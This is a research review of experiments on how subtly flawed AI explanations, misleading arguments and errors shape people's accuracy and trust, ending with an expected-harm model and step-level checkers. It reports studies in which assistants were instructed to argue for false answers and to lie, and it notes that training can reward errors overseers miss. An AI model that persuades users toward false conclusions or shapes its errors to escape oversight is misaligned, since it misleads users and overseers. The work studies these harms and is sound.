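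A person can often classify buildings by resemblance without being able to say what buildings of the same style have in common. The researchers also chose photographs that clearly showed each style's features, which made this easier. An unusual building might have exposed the wrong reasons, but the test included none.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer harm in medicine. In a randomized trial with 111 medical students, misleading explanations from an AI system made diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. After misleading explanations, the students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The published summary does not separate misleading explanations of right answers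 from those of wrong ones, so the trial may be better evidence about bad explanations in general than about wrong explanations of right answers.

### Explanations that are partly right

Baer and colleagues varied how wrong the explanations were, whereas the experiments on birds, puzzles and buildings treated each explanation as either right or wrong. They showed 200 people line graphs that an AI system had supposedly sorted into two classes, with a highlight over the part meant to explain its choice. Depending on the group, the highlight overlapped 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part that actually determined the class. Participants predicted the class of 20 graphs with feedback, then 20 more without it. The graphs were artificial, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

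Predictions in the second set were less accurate with 70% or 55% overlap than with full overlap. Reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% made no difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. An explanation with few enough errors may work about as well as a perfect one, but the data don't show how few that is.

The average also hides how the harm was distributed. Errors in the highlighting did not make everyone slightly worse at predicting. They reduced the number of people who learned the pattern at all. If a share $q$ of people learn the pattern and predict correctly at a rate $a$, while everyone else guesses between the two classes, the average accuracy is

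$$qa + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that people who learn the pattern are right 95% of the time, and everyone else guesses and is right 50% of the time. If 40% of people learn the pattern, average accuracy is 68%, and if only 20% do, it is 59%. The nine-point drop comes entirely from the one person in five who goes from 95% accuracy to guessing. Even with fully correct highlights, only some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted well above chance.

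Some people predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI system had used. Much the same happened with the descriptions of buildings, so a test of performance alone can miss a false belief about what the system used. People also judged their own understanding poorly when the highlights contained errors. Their ratings were related to their accuracy only in the group with full overlap.

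A highlight in this experiment was correct if it showed what the AI system had used, even if the system had no good reason to use it. Correct highlights were therefore faithful in the sense introduced earlier, but this is different from an argument being sound. The participants still had the highlights in the second set of graphs, so the experiment doesn't show what they could have done without any explanation.

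### When bad explanations made people follow less

Explanations made false labels on news headlines more persuasive, but bogus explanations had the opposite effect in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023). The study's 80 participants read the lyrics of ten old Eurovision songs, heard 20 seconds of each, and guessed whether it had come first or last in the contest. They then saw an AI system's predictions and could change their answers. Half of them also saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer people followed the system's suggestions when they saw these explanations than when they saw none.

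In the other experiments, novices shown mismatched photographs also followed the system less. The consequences differ because the bird and building experiments measured harm when the advice was right, whereas the song predictions were right only half the time. The researchers generated these predictions by contradicting about half of each person's right answers, then choosing the rest to reach 50% accuracy. For someone who got seven songs right, the system contradicted three of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. Changing all four answers would have lowered the score from seven to five, so that person was better off ignoring the system.

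The subject may also have helped. Spillner and colleagues chose the contest because most people have some feeling for whether a song is a winner. Someone who can't tell Art Deco from Art Nouveau has much less knowledge to check a wrong explanation against. The bogus explanations were also easier to see through than those about buildings. The researchers worried that ChatGPT's first attempts were too plausible, so they chose lines of lyrics at random to make them less convincing. Some explanations mentioned the singer's emotive delivery, although participants had been told that the system knew only the artist, country and lyrics.

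Chance differences between the groups could also be the cause. Before seeing any predictions, the group that would get explanations scored 70%, compared with 63% for the other group, and took significantly longer. More careful people with better first answers had less reason to change them, regardless of the explanations.

People who saw the bogus explanations also reported more trust in the system, even though they followed it less and were more critical of its performance. But only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire, so this contradiction may not appear in a larger sample.

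### From short explanations to longer arguments

Language models wrote the text in the building and song experiments, and the logic puzzles imitated a chatbot's replies. The bird descriptions came from an older system that could do little more than list features. All of this text is closer to what a chatbot user reads than a set of photographs or a highlighted graph, which contains no premises or steps. Morrison and colleagues found their clearest effects with photographs, and Baer and colleagues used only highlights, so neither result applies directly to written arguments.

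The written explanations were also short, and the researchers chose or created the errors in them. Nobody had to follow a long argument with nine correct steps and one wrong one. Readers of such an argument have fewer reasons to reject the right answer, but a faulty rule is harder to notice among so many correct steps. These experiments can't show which effect would matter more.

A faulty rule may also do more harm when people can't compare a new case with ones they have already seen. Someone who has seen a dozen labelled buildings can compare a new one with them, but a patient who learns from a chatbot that a screening test works because it raises five-year survival has no such examples, and the next test may raise survival without saving anyone. An experiment could test this by explaining right answers with a faulty rule and then giving people new cases where the rule gives a wrong answer.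 For example, someone who learned from 16/64 to cancel matching digits would wrongly reduce 12/24 to 1/4.

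## How errors change trust over repeated use

Someone who uses the same AI system for months learns about the system as well as the tasks it explains. Ideally, the user's trust is calibrated, meaning it rises and falls with the system's actual accuracy. A calibrated user follows the system where it is usually right and checks or ignores it where it is often wrong.

But users can only react to errors they notice. If a system gets a share $e$ of its answers wrong, and the user notices a share $h$ of those errors, the system seems to be wrong at a rate of

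$$e \times h.$$

Suppose one assistant gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, each time by leaving out a premise that the conclusion needs. Park and colleagues' participants caught 39.4% of omissions, so a user with the same detection rate would notice about eight of the 20 errors. Another assistant makes only eight errors in 100, all so plain that the user notices every one. The two assistants seem equally reliable to the user, although the first is wrong two and a half times as often. The gap between perceived and actual reliability may be wider in practice, because Park and colleagues asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, and chatbot users aren't asked this. Telling users the right answer after each reply would raise $h$, the share of errors they notice, to 1.

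### Assistants that are always, sometimes or never right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference such feedback makes. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant (GPT-4.5 or, in the last experiment, GPT-5) and answered those again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

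In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. Participants with feedback learned the right answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how many people then switched to the assistant's answer.

| Experiment | Feedback | Confidence before the fifth conversation | Always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
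|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | not tested |

Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because it randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. With feedback, people followed the always-right assistant far more often than the always-wrong one. Without it, they failed to tell the two apart. The always-wrong assistant persuaded 48% and the always-right one 38%, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35), so it doesn't show that bad assistants are more persuasive.

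The fifth question in Experiment 3 was always one that the participant had answered correctly and confidently, so everyone who switched was misled. This makes the 67% look less reassuring, because trust that matches a system's record can still be misplaced on a particular question. Participants had correctly learned that the assistant was reliable, which made them more likely to believe its one wrong answer.

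Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. Experiment 4 gives some support for this. The AI system persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 90% of those who had seen it get four out of four right, which is not a significant rise. But the researchers acknowledge that this comparison is poor, because the system argued for the truth more often in the first conversation than in the last. In a fairer comparison, chosen after seeing the data, persuasion rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04). In Experiment 3, people followed the always-right assistant much more often with feedback than without it. It seems trust can also grow when people can see that the answers are right.

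An assistant that is right half the time on two-choice questions does no better than chance, so its record is no reason to follow it. People still followed it 80% of the time in Experiment 1, when they had feedback but little confidence in their own answers. In Experiment 4, when participants were more confident, they followed it 55% of the time. In Experiment 2, without feedback, they followed it 88% of the time, about as often as they followed the other assistants.

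Some of this switching would have happened anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of switching at random as

$$\frac{1-c}{2},$$

where $c$ is the person's starting confidence, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. In Experiment 1 this averaged 40%, so the 61% who followed the always-wrong assistant were well above chance but not by as much as the raw figure suggests. In Experiment 3 it was about 3%, and the 21% who followed that assistant after feedback were not clearly above it (p = 0.07).

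### Noticing errors without losing trust

People who got no feedback still detected some errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, they switched to the assistant's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% of the time when it was false. Yet by the fifth conversation, they relied about as much on an assistant that had been wrong four times as on one that had been right four times. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

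Participants' ratings of the assistant didn't always match their behavior. In Experiment 1, where feedback exposed every error, they rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them still took its advice on the last question. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong, and rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead participants.

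Some older experiments found that people can judge an adviser without feedback. In a 2000 experiment that Jones and colleagues discuss, Yaniv and Kleinberger had people estimate the dates of historical events with the help of an adviser's estimates. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable, but people have no such clue when the adviser only chooses between two answers. An assistant that can argue at length may also make even an unlikely answer sound reasonable.

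The argument did matter in Experiment 3. A message that only stated which answer was correct persuaded 17% of the participants who saw it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. In Danry and colleagues' main experiment, the label alone accounted for most of the harm, but participants could not discuss it with the system.

Feedback as quick and clear as in these experiments is rare outside a laboratory. Bad financial or dietary advice may take years to show its effects, and a rejected job application has many possible causes. Some historical or personal questions are never settled. However, the participants had only five short conversations, and no money depended on their answers. People with more at stake might check more, and they might learn things over months of use that they couldn't learn in one session.

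### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues had some participants play the adviser, with the same instructions as the AI system. Across all conversations, the decision-maker ended up with the adviser's assigned answer 83% of the time when the adviser was the AI system and 65% of the time when it was a person.

A good record also helped human advisers less than it helped the AI system. On the last question, human advisers who had been right every time persuaded 51%, and those who had been right half of the time persuaded 45%, a difference that could be chance. For the AI system, the gap was 35 points. The human advisers may have gained less because they often didn't know the subject and couldn't explain even a right answer well. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the AI system. The experiment compared a fluent AI system with strangers who had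 been assigned a position, so we can't infer from it whether someone would trust a chatbot over their own doctor.

Human advisers did much better when they argued for the truth (65%) than for a falsehood (33%). The AI system's advantage from being right was smaller (78% compared with 63%) and not quite statistically significant. However, the experiment couldn't establish that the human and AI advantages differ.

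### False and misleading statements

A language model also coded all 3,563 conversations from the four experiments for features such as false statements, misleading statements and flattery. When an AI system argued for a false answer, 94% of its conversations contained a false statement and 68% contained a misleading one. Human and AI persuaders misled people without saying anything false in only 51 of all the conversations, or 1.4%. Even if all 51 came from the half or so in which the persuader had to defend a false answer, the rate among those would be about 3%.

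Pure paltering was therefore very rare here, but the researchers had explicitly allowed the models to lie, and a model limited to true statements might palter more. The coding of misleading statements is also unreliable, because two researchers who coded a sample by hand agreed much less about which statements were misleading (κ = 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than about other features.

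In Experiment 4, AI systems made a false statement in 4.8% of the conversations in which they argued for a true answer, compared with 35% for human advisers. Nearly half of the AI cases concerned whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. The model correctly argued that it would, but gave the height of Mount Everest at that scale as 0.15 mm, about four times the correct 0.04 mm. A user who was then told only the right answer would see that the model's conclusion was correct but would not learn that its premise was false.

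### Which errors cost the most trust

When users can see an AI tool's errors, they trust it less as the errors increase, though perhaps their trust falls less than it should. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing at one, three or five of them. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn $0.50 each time it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

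If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, that chance would be worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25 on average. Bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. This may be partly because people had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they couldn't be sure from its record how well they would do with it. Ten attempts are also a small sample, so people could reasonably change their minds only a little.

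Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to reduce trust more than failures on complex ones, because a tool that fails at easy things seems unpredictable. The bids hardly differed, at $0.23 and $0.25 (p = 0.16). In a questionnaire, however, people's general expectations of AI fell slightly more after failures on simple diagrams.

The timing and severity of an error may also affect trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people play either a military operator or a social media moderator and review 14 images that an AI system had labelled as harmful or harmless. Most saw one false alarm, either minor or severe, which came first, last or at a random point. A control group saw no errors. Trust was lowest after a severe false alarm on the last image, at 2.72 out of 5, compared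 with 3.35 after a minor one in the same position.

The system was right 13 times out of 14 wherever the error fell, so trust based on accuracy alone would not depend on timing. A late error could reasonably suggest that a system is getting worse, but people may simply give more weight to what they saw last. Severity is a better reason for losing trust, because a severe error does more harm. The clear differences appeared only in the military role, and the combined effect of timing and severity weakened when the researchers left out the control group (p = 0.08). Participants rated their trust right after the last image, so the study didn't test whether trust would have recovered.

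### Explanations that make errors harder to notice

Users sometimes have the information to catch an error but must compare it with the system's output to do so. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants and an algorithm's score for each applicant's suitability. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. After seeing these, participants gave their own scores, which differed from the algorithm's by an average of 14.7 points when the algorithm's score was accurate and 26.9 points when it was too low, so they had evidently noticed that something was wrong.

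People seem to have noticed the inaccurate scores because the scores surprised them. They found these scores less expected than accurate ones, and those who were more surprised trusted the system less and moved further from its score. This is consistent with errors reducing trust by violating expectations. However, the same questionnaires measured both surprise and trust, so people who already distrusted the algorithm might also have called its scores unexpected.

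Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how the applicant's grades, experience and skills had affected the score. For the inaccurate scores, the charts were wrong too. One showed that an applicant's final grade and English had lowered the score, though the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Comparing the chart with the CV should have exposed the error. But people who saw charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't (p = 0.003). For accurate scores, the charts made little difference. The charts also made people feel they understood the algorithm better.

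Hunsicker and colleagues predicted that explanations would help, but they found the opposite in an exploratory analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. They collected the data in 2022, and the explanations were charts rather than written reasoning. A chatbot's explanation is usually longer and more fluent than a bar chart, which could make it more convincing but also gives a careful reader more to check.

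### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who admit they don't know something have a reason to look it up. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI system, which was almost always wrong because the researchers had picked details that rarely appear in text online.

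In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those with access to it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The result was similar when the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. People then declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

Across the groups with no money at stake, people's accuracy also fell, from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, so some people must have accepted the system's wrong answers in place of right ones they already had or could have worked out. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

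Some groups earned $0.10 for a right answer and lost $0.10 for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Payment made people consult the AI system less and raised the accuracy of those who had access to it, from 11% to 16% in one experiment. But paid participants with AI still declined only 8% of the questions in that experiment, compared with 41% for paid participants without it.

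Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, and people that confident ought to answer. Those without AI averaged 37.7 and still answered 79% of the questions, so they probably guessed more than the payments justified. The AI system may mainly have made people overconfident, and therefore less likely to say "I don't know". All the questions were about films, and the experiments don't show how often people would decline to answer if the advice were usually right, in which case declining less would often be better.

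### Expert teams that were rarely misled

The strongest evidence that people can resist bad advice over repeated use comes from quiz tournaments. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had 23 experienced players form nine teams and choose AI systems to play with. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Teams that were right at first switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, while teams that were wrong at first failed to adopt a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time. Accuracy rose from 42.8% for first answers to 81.7% for final ones.

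The 1.7% covers every case in which the team was right at first, including many in which at least one AI system agreed with it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the assistant always disagreed on the last question, so the cases where both AI systems gave the same wrong answer are a closer comparison. Teams abandoned a right answer in more than 10% of those cases. That is still far below the 67% of participants whom a previously reliable assistant talked out of a right answer in Experiment 3, but the quiz systems weren't designed to mislead anyone.

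Agreement from an AI system could also make a team stick to its own mistake. When one AI system gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time.

The teams improved with practice. When the two AI systems disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% later. They had many chances to learn because they could see during play which systems answered correctly. In another part of the game, where AI systems could answer without asking the team, one interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team muted the system at once. But teams usually muted systems later than they should have, often after the systems had already lost them points.

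Knowing the subject probably helped these players, but it may not be enough to keep people from being persuaded. Jones and colleagues found that people who rated their own expertise higher were no harder to persuade, although only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. Quiz players presumably enjoy thinking hard more than most people do, and they also had teammates to argue with and were playing for a score.

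## Whether it does more harm than plainly wrong output

The quiz team that heard "Willy Wonka" muted its AI system at once, so the system could do no further damage. A more plausible wrong answer might have kept it in the game for longer. Many people conclude from cases like this that partly correct but unsound reasoning does more harm than plainly wrong output, because readers reject obvious nonsense but act on answers that seem plausible. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly argues that mistakes become harder to spot the more a model's language resembles understanding, and that users assume an answer is right if it sounds right, particularly when they are short of time.

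The opposing view is that plainly wrong output is worse. It can be much further from the truth, so it is more harmful when someone does believe it. It may also contain nothing useful, whereas a mostly correct answer at least gives the reader some true information.

The first claim is partly true by definition, since readers rarely act on an error they notice at once. But output can be completely false without being plainly wrong. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts evaluated language models' answers to scholarly questions. Invented citation details were very common, but the experts rarely caught them, and one did so only because the mistake was in the expert's own name.

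Whether a reader notices an error can also depend on what they already know. A participant in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of people who use language models regularly, reported that a model had recommended sterilizing live frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. Someone with experience of frogs would know that, but a new student might not.

### Expected harm

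The two views disagree about several quantities at once, and it helps to separate them. The expected harm per answer from a type of flaw is

$$H = f \times m \times a \times L$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that contain the flaw, $m$ is the share of those flaws that readers miss, $a$ is the share of missed flaws that they act on, and $L$ is the average loss when they do.

Suppose a company asks an AI system 1,000 questions about tax. In 50 answers, the system leaves out a condition that a deduction depends on. In another 50, it makes a plain mistake, such as applying a tax that the company's country doesn't have. The staff miss 60% of the omissions, about the rate in Park and colleagues' experiment, and 10% of the plain mistakes. They act on 45% of the errors they miss of each kind. If every error they act on costs $200, the omissions do six times as much harm as the plain mistakes.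 If an omission costs only $20 and a plain mistake still costs $200, the plain mistakes do more harm.

| Type of error | Errors | Missed | Acted on, if missed | Loss per error acted on | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake | 50 | 10% | 45% | $200 | $450 |
| Omission, same loss | 50 | 60% | 45% | $200 | $2,700 |
| Omission, smaller loss | 50 | 60% | 45% | $20 | $270 |

At these rates, the omissions do more harm in total if each does more than a sixth as much harm as a plain mistake. Whether they do depends on the subject and on the conclusion the reader acts on. A mostly correct argument often ends close to the truth, as when an estimate is slightly too high, but one bad step can also lead to a conclusion that is far from it. In the screening argument, every statement before the conclusion is true, yet a health service that acted on it could pay for a test that saves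 nobody.

The formula leaves out the cost of errors people catch. Participants in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* distinguished between output that merely fails, which makes extra work, and output that does lasting damage if someone acts on it. If redoing a rejected answer takes $10 of staff time, the 45 plain mistakes the company catches add $450, which doubles the harm from plain mistakes, while the 20 omissions it catches add only $200.

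How often each kind of error occurs can also change over time, because developers train models on overseers' verdicts. Suppose that overseers miss errors at the same rates as the company's staff, and that each round of training removes half of the errors they catch and none of those they miss. Plain mistakes then fall by 45% per round and omissions by 20%. After five rounds, about 16 of the 50 omissions remain but only 2 or 3 of the plain mistakes. The omissions then do about four times as much harm, even if an undetected omission costs $20 and an undetected plain mistake costs $200. Real training may have worse results, since it can reward the errors that overseers miss.

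### Near misses in reports of illegal content

The closest experiment to a direct test concerns illegal posts on social media. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report such posts and explain why they are illegal. Facebook's German form asks which provision of the law a post violates, which is hard to answer without legal training. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested how well people answer this question when an AI system gives them wrong advice.

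The participants were 489 people in Germany, recruited through Prolific, a site for paid studies. Each went through a simulated feed of twelve posts, ten harmless and two illegal, and reported the illegal ones by choosing a provision. The two illegal posts were versions of the same case, which involved banned symbols, public incitement to crime, incitement to hatred or illegal drug sales, depending on the participant.

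The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. After they excluded participants who had technical problems or reported harmless posts, 450 remained, 150 in each group. One group had no AI system. Another saw a single recommended provision with a short reason for it. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none of them recommended. In both groups with AI, the system was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other, and the type of error varied at random between participants:

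- A *near miss* pointed to a provision close to the right one. For a post that called refugees an infestation and demanded their removal, the right provision was incitement to hatred, and a near miss was incitement to crime.
- An *overbreadth* error pointed to a related provision that was too broad, such as defamation of religions.
- An *out-of-scope* error pointed to an irrelevant provision, such as forgery of data.

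The table shows how often people chose the right provision. The figures for each type of error are estimates based on the published odds ratios and group sizes, and they do not account for small differences between the legal cases.

| AI output | One provision recommended | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong, all types | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Near miss | about 23% | about 76% |
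| Overbreadth | about 44% | about 78% |
| Out of scope | about 75% | about 70% |

When the system recommended one provision, near misses reduced accuracy by far the most. The odds of a right answer were about ten times as high after an out-of-scope recommendation as after a near miss. The figure for each type of error comes from only 44 to 54 people, so the true ratio could be from about 4 to 28, but the odds are very unlikely to be equal.

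The experiment fixes $f$, since everyone gets exactly one error, and gives a good idea of $m \times a$, but it doesn't measure $L$. Sekwenz and colleagues scored how far each answer was from the right one, from 0 for the right provision to 3 for an irrelevant one, with a near miss scoring 1. Suppose everyone who answered wrongly had chosen the provision that the system recommended. For every 100 people, near misses would then add up to 77 points and out-of-scope errors to 75. If an irrelevant provision harms a platform three times as much as a neighbouring one, the two types of error do practically the same harm. The difference could well be that large, because a moderator who receives a hateful post reported as incitement to crime will probably still see what is wrong with it, whereas a report filed under forgery of data may go to the wrong team.

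Showing participants arguments for and against nearly eliminated the extra damage from near misses. This is more impressive because the researchers gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments than its competitors, though some of the other provisions had only placeholder text, which may have looked odd to participants. Sekwenz and colleagues' odds ratios suggest that the format didn't help with out-of-scope errors, where accuracy was slightly lower with the arguments than with a single recommendation, although the researchers say it helped with every type of error.

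The arguments also took time to read. When the system was right, people typically took 236 seconds with the arguments and 204 seconds with a single recommendation. They were also less accurate with the arguments in those cases (82.0% compared with 86.7%), but that difference could be due to chance.

The most important result missing from the paper is the accuracy of the people who had no AI system. Many of them may also have confused incitement to hatred with incitement to crime. If so, a near miss mostly failed to correct a mistake that people would have made anyway, and the system caused less of the damage than the 23% suggests.

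The design may also have made wrong advice easier to resist than usual. The two illegal posts were versions of the same case, so anyone who got the correct advice first had already seen the right provision. The wrong advice consisted of an incorrect recommendation and a short reason, so the experiment tests nearly correct answers more directly than it tests long arguments with one bad step.

### True stories about vaccines

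A type of content that persuades each reader only slightly can still do the most harm if enough people see it. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how links on Facebook affected Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. People wrote the content, so the study bears on AI systems only by analogy.

The researchers measured how headlines from 130 vaccine stories changed survey participants' intention to get vaccinated. They used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 links on Facebook's roughly 233 million American users between January and March 2021. They defined a link's impact as its persuasive effect combined with the number of people who saw it.

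Fact-checkers had flagged some of the links as misinformation, including those claiming that the vaccines contained microchips. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, flagged links were more likely than unflagged ones to discourage viewers from getting vaccinated. But they received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links, or 0.3%. Flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on vaccines lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

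Since each view of an unflagged link had less effect, those links must have had more than 46 times as many views as the flagged ones, or over 400 million. A good part of these came from one *Chicago Tribune* article, seen by more than 50 million people, which reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a vaccine and that the authorities were investigating why. Nothing in the headline is false, but it suggests that the vaccine killed him and leaves out how many healthy people die in any two weeks, which readers would need to know to judge that. VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* reports that the best predictor of a story's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines are a health risk.

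The 46-fold difference is an estimate based on people's stated intentions, and nobody checked whether individual users later got vaccinated. Unflagged links weren't necessarily accurate, because fact-checkers can't read everything. Flagged links may also have had few views partly because Facebook limits the spread of content that fact-checkers reject. In that case, the study doesn't show that plain falsehoods are harmless, because it estimated their effect after Facebook had already limited the spread of many of them.

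Something similar may happen with chatbots. A developer can screen answers for well-known false claims, much as Facebook's fact-checkers did, but an answer that lists true reports of deaths after vaccination would pass. Screening would lower $f$ for plain falsehoods but not for misleading answers. But a chatbot's answer doesn't spread through a feed, so the number of people who see a misleading argument depends on how many ask a question that prompts it.

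### The case against the claim

One objection is that expected harm leaves out benefits. Partly correct output contains truth that people can use, such as a hundred good lines of code alongside one bug. In Cheng and colleagues' medical experiment, models' analyses turned some right answers wrong but still raised accuracy overall. In the tax example, the 50 answers with omissions cost the company $2,900, including the time spent on those it catches. They would still be worth having if the true parts of each saved more than $58 in advisers' fees. A plain mistake is less likely to come with anything that useful, though an answer with one absurd line can be fine otherwise.

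This is a good reason to keep using a system that makes subtle errors. It doesn't help a developer decide which errors to fix first, because fixing the omissions would save the $2,900 and keep the useful parts.

Outright falsehood can also persuade people more strongly than misleading truth. The flagged links had more effect per view than the unflagged ones, and Costello and colleagues' chatbot was much less persuasive in arguing for conspiracy theories when they restricted it to accurate claims. Jones and colleagues' always-wrong assistant, which they allowed to lie, still persuaded about half of the people who got no feedback. These results count against the idea that an argument misleads best when most of it is true. But a lie that persuades people wasn't plainly wrong to them, so the results provide little evidence about errors that readers notice at once.

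The loss also depends on how well people would have done without the AI system. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compared two kinds of decision aid, one that made mistakes where people tend to make them and one that made mistakes where people are usually right. The second aid reduced people's accuracy on cases they found easy, while the first improved it. But the second helped more on hard cases, because it was more likely to be right when people were wrong, and it improved accuracy slightly more overall.

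These results show that errors on easy questions can do harm, because some people followed bad advice on questions they would otherwise have got right. But an aid that makes the same mistakes as its users does less harm than a count of its wrong answers suggests, because users would have got many of those answers wrong anyway. If 40% of the company's staff would have overlooked the same tax conditions without AI, the harm from the system's omissions falls from $2,700 to $1,620. The harm from plain mistakes stays at $450, because nobody would have invented a foreign tax. In this example, the omissions still do more harm than the plain mistakes, but 3.6 times as much instead of 6 times.

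Finally, some readers check well. Gor and colleagues' expert quiz teams rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and Sekwenz and colleagues' participants resisted most near misses when they saw arguments on both sides. If a reader misses 10% of omissions and 10% of plain mistakes, the difference in harm depends entirely on how often each occurs, how often people act on the errors they miss, and how much they lose as a result. Experts also notice more errors in their own field, but an organisation may use AI because it has no expert to ask.

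### Few experiments include plainly wrong output

Most of the experiments that people cite for the claim can't test it, because they compare subtle flaws with one another or with correct reasoning. Park and colleagues, for example, compared omissions with contradictions and invented details, and Teng and colleagues compared misleading medical explanations with correct ones and with no explanation. Such studies can show that a subtle flaw does harm, but they would also need a group that sees an obvious flaw to show that the subtle one does more.

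Two earlier results come closer to testing the claim, and both support the part that concerns $m$ and $a$. In Morrison and colleagues' bird experiment, experts gave up a right answer less often when the photographs supporting the system's wrong answer visibly didn't match. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators approved more of the wrong programs after training had made the errors less obvious. Neither study measured the harm that a misidentified bird or an approved bug would cause.

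A fairer test would give all readers the same wrong conclusion and vary only the argument for it, with an obvious blunder for some and a hidden gap for others. It would need a comparison group without AI, to show which mistakes people make anyway, and real payments that depend on participants' decisions. This test would measure only how often each type of error misleads people. Acting on the same wrong conclusion does the same harm whichever argument led to it, so the researchers would also have to collect errors from ordinary use and compare the losses.

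## How automated checkers find flawed steps

Step-level checkers and model judges read reasoning in ordinary language. A proof assistant checks every inference mechanically, but only after someone has translated the proof into a formal language. Most evidence on how well these methods work comes from mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether an argument holds.

### Scoring each step

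A step-level checker takes a problem and a solution divided into steps. For each step $t$, it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the step is right, given the problem and the steps before it. The checker is usually a language model trained on labelled steps. People can label each step right or wrong. A cheaper method is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. This method can label a bad step as good, because a model can still reach the right answer after a bad step, as in false-positive solutions.

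The step scores then have to become one score for the whole solution. Two common choices are the product and the minimum:

$$S_{\text{product}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t \qquad\qquad S_{\text{minimum}} = \min_{t}\, p_t$$

If each $p_t$ is the true chance that step $t$ is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, then the product is the chance that the whole solution is free of errors, even if errors are not independent. Taking the minimum instead scores a solution by its lowest $p_t$.

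The product and the minimum of the step scores can rank solutions differently. Suppose one solution has twenty steps that each score 0.98, and another has nineteen steps at 0.999 and one at 0.70. The product is slightly higher for the second solution (0.69 to 0.67), but the minimum is much higher for the first (0.98 to 0.70). The product is the better choice if the scores are accurate probabilities, but they often aren't. If a checker gives 0.98 to correct steps, the product for a sound forty-step proof will be 0.45, just because the proof is long. The minimum avoids this length penalty, but it doesn't reflect small doubts that add up over many steps.

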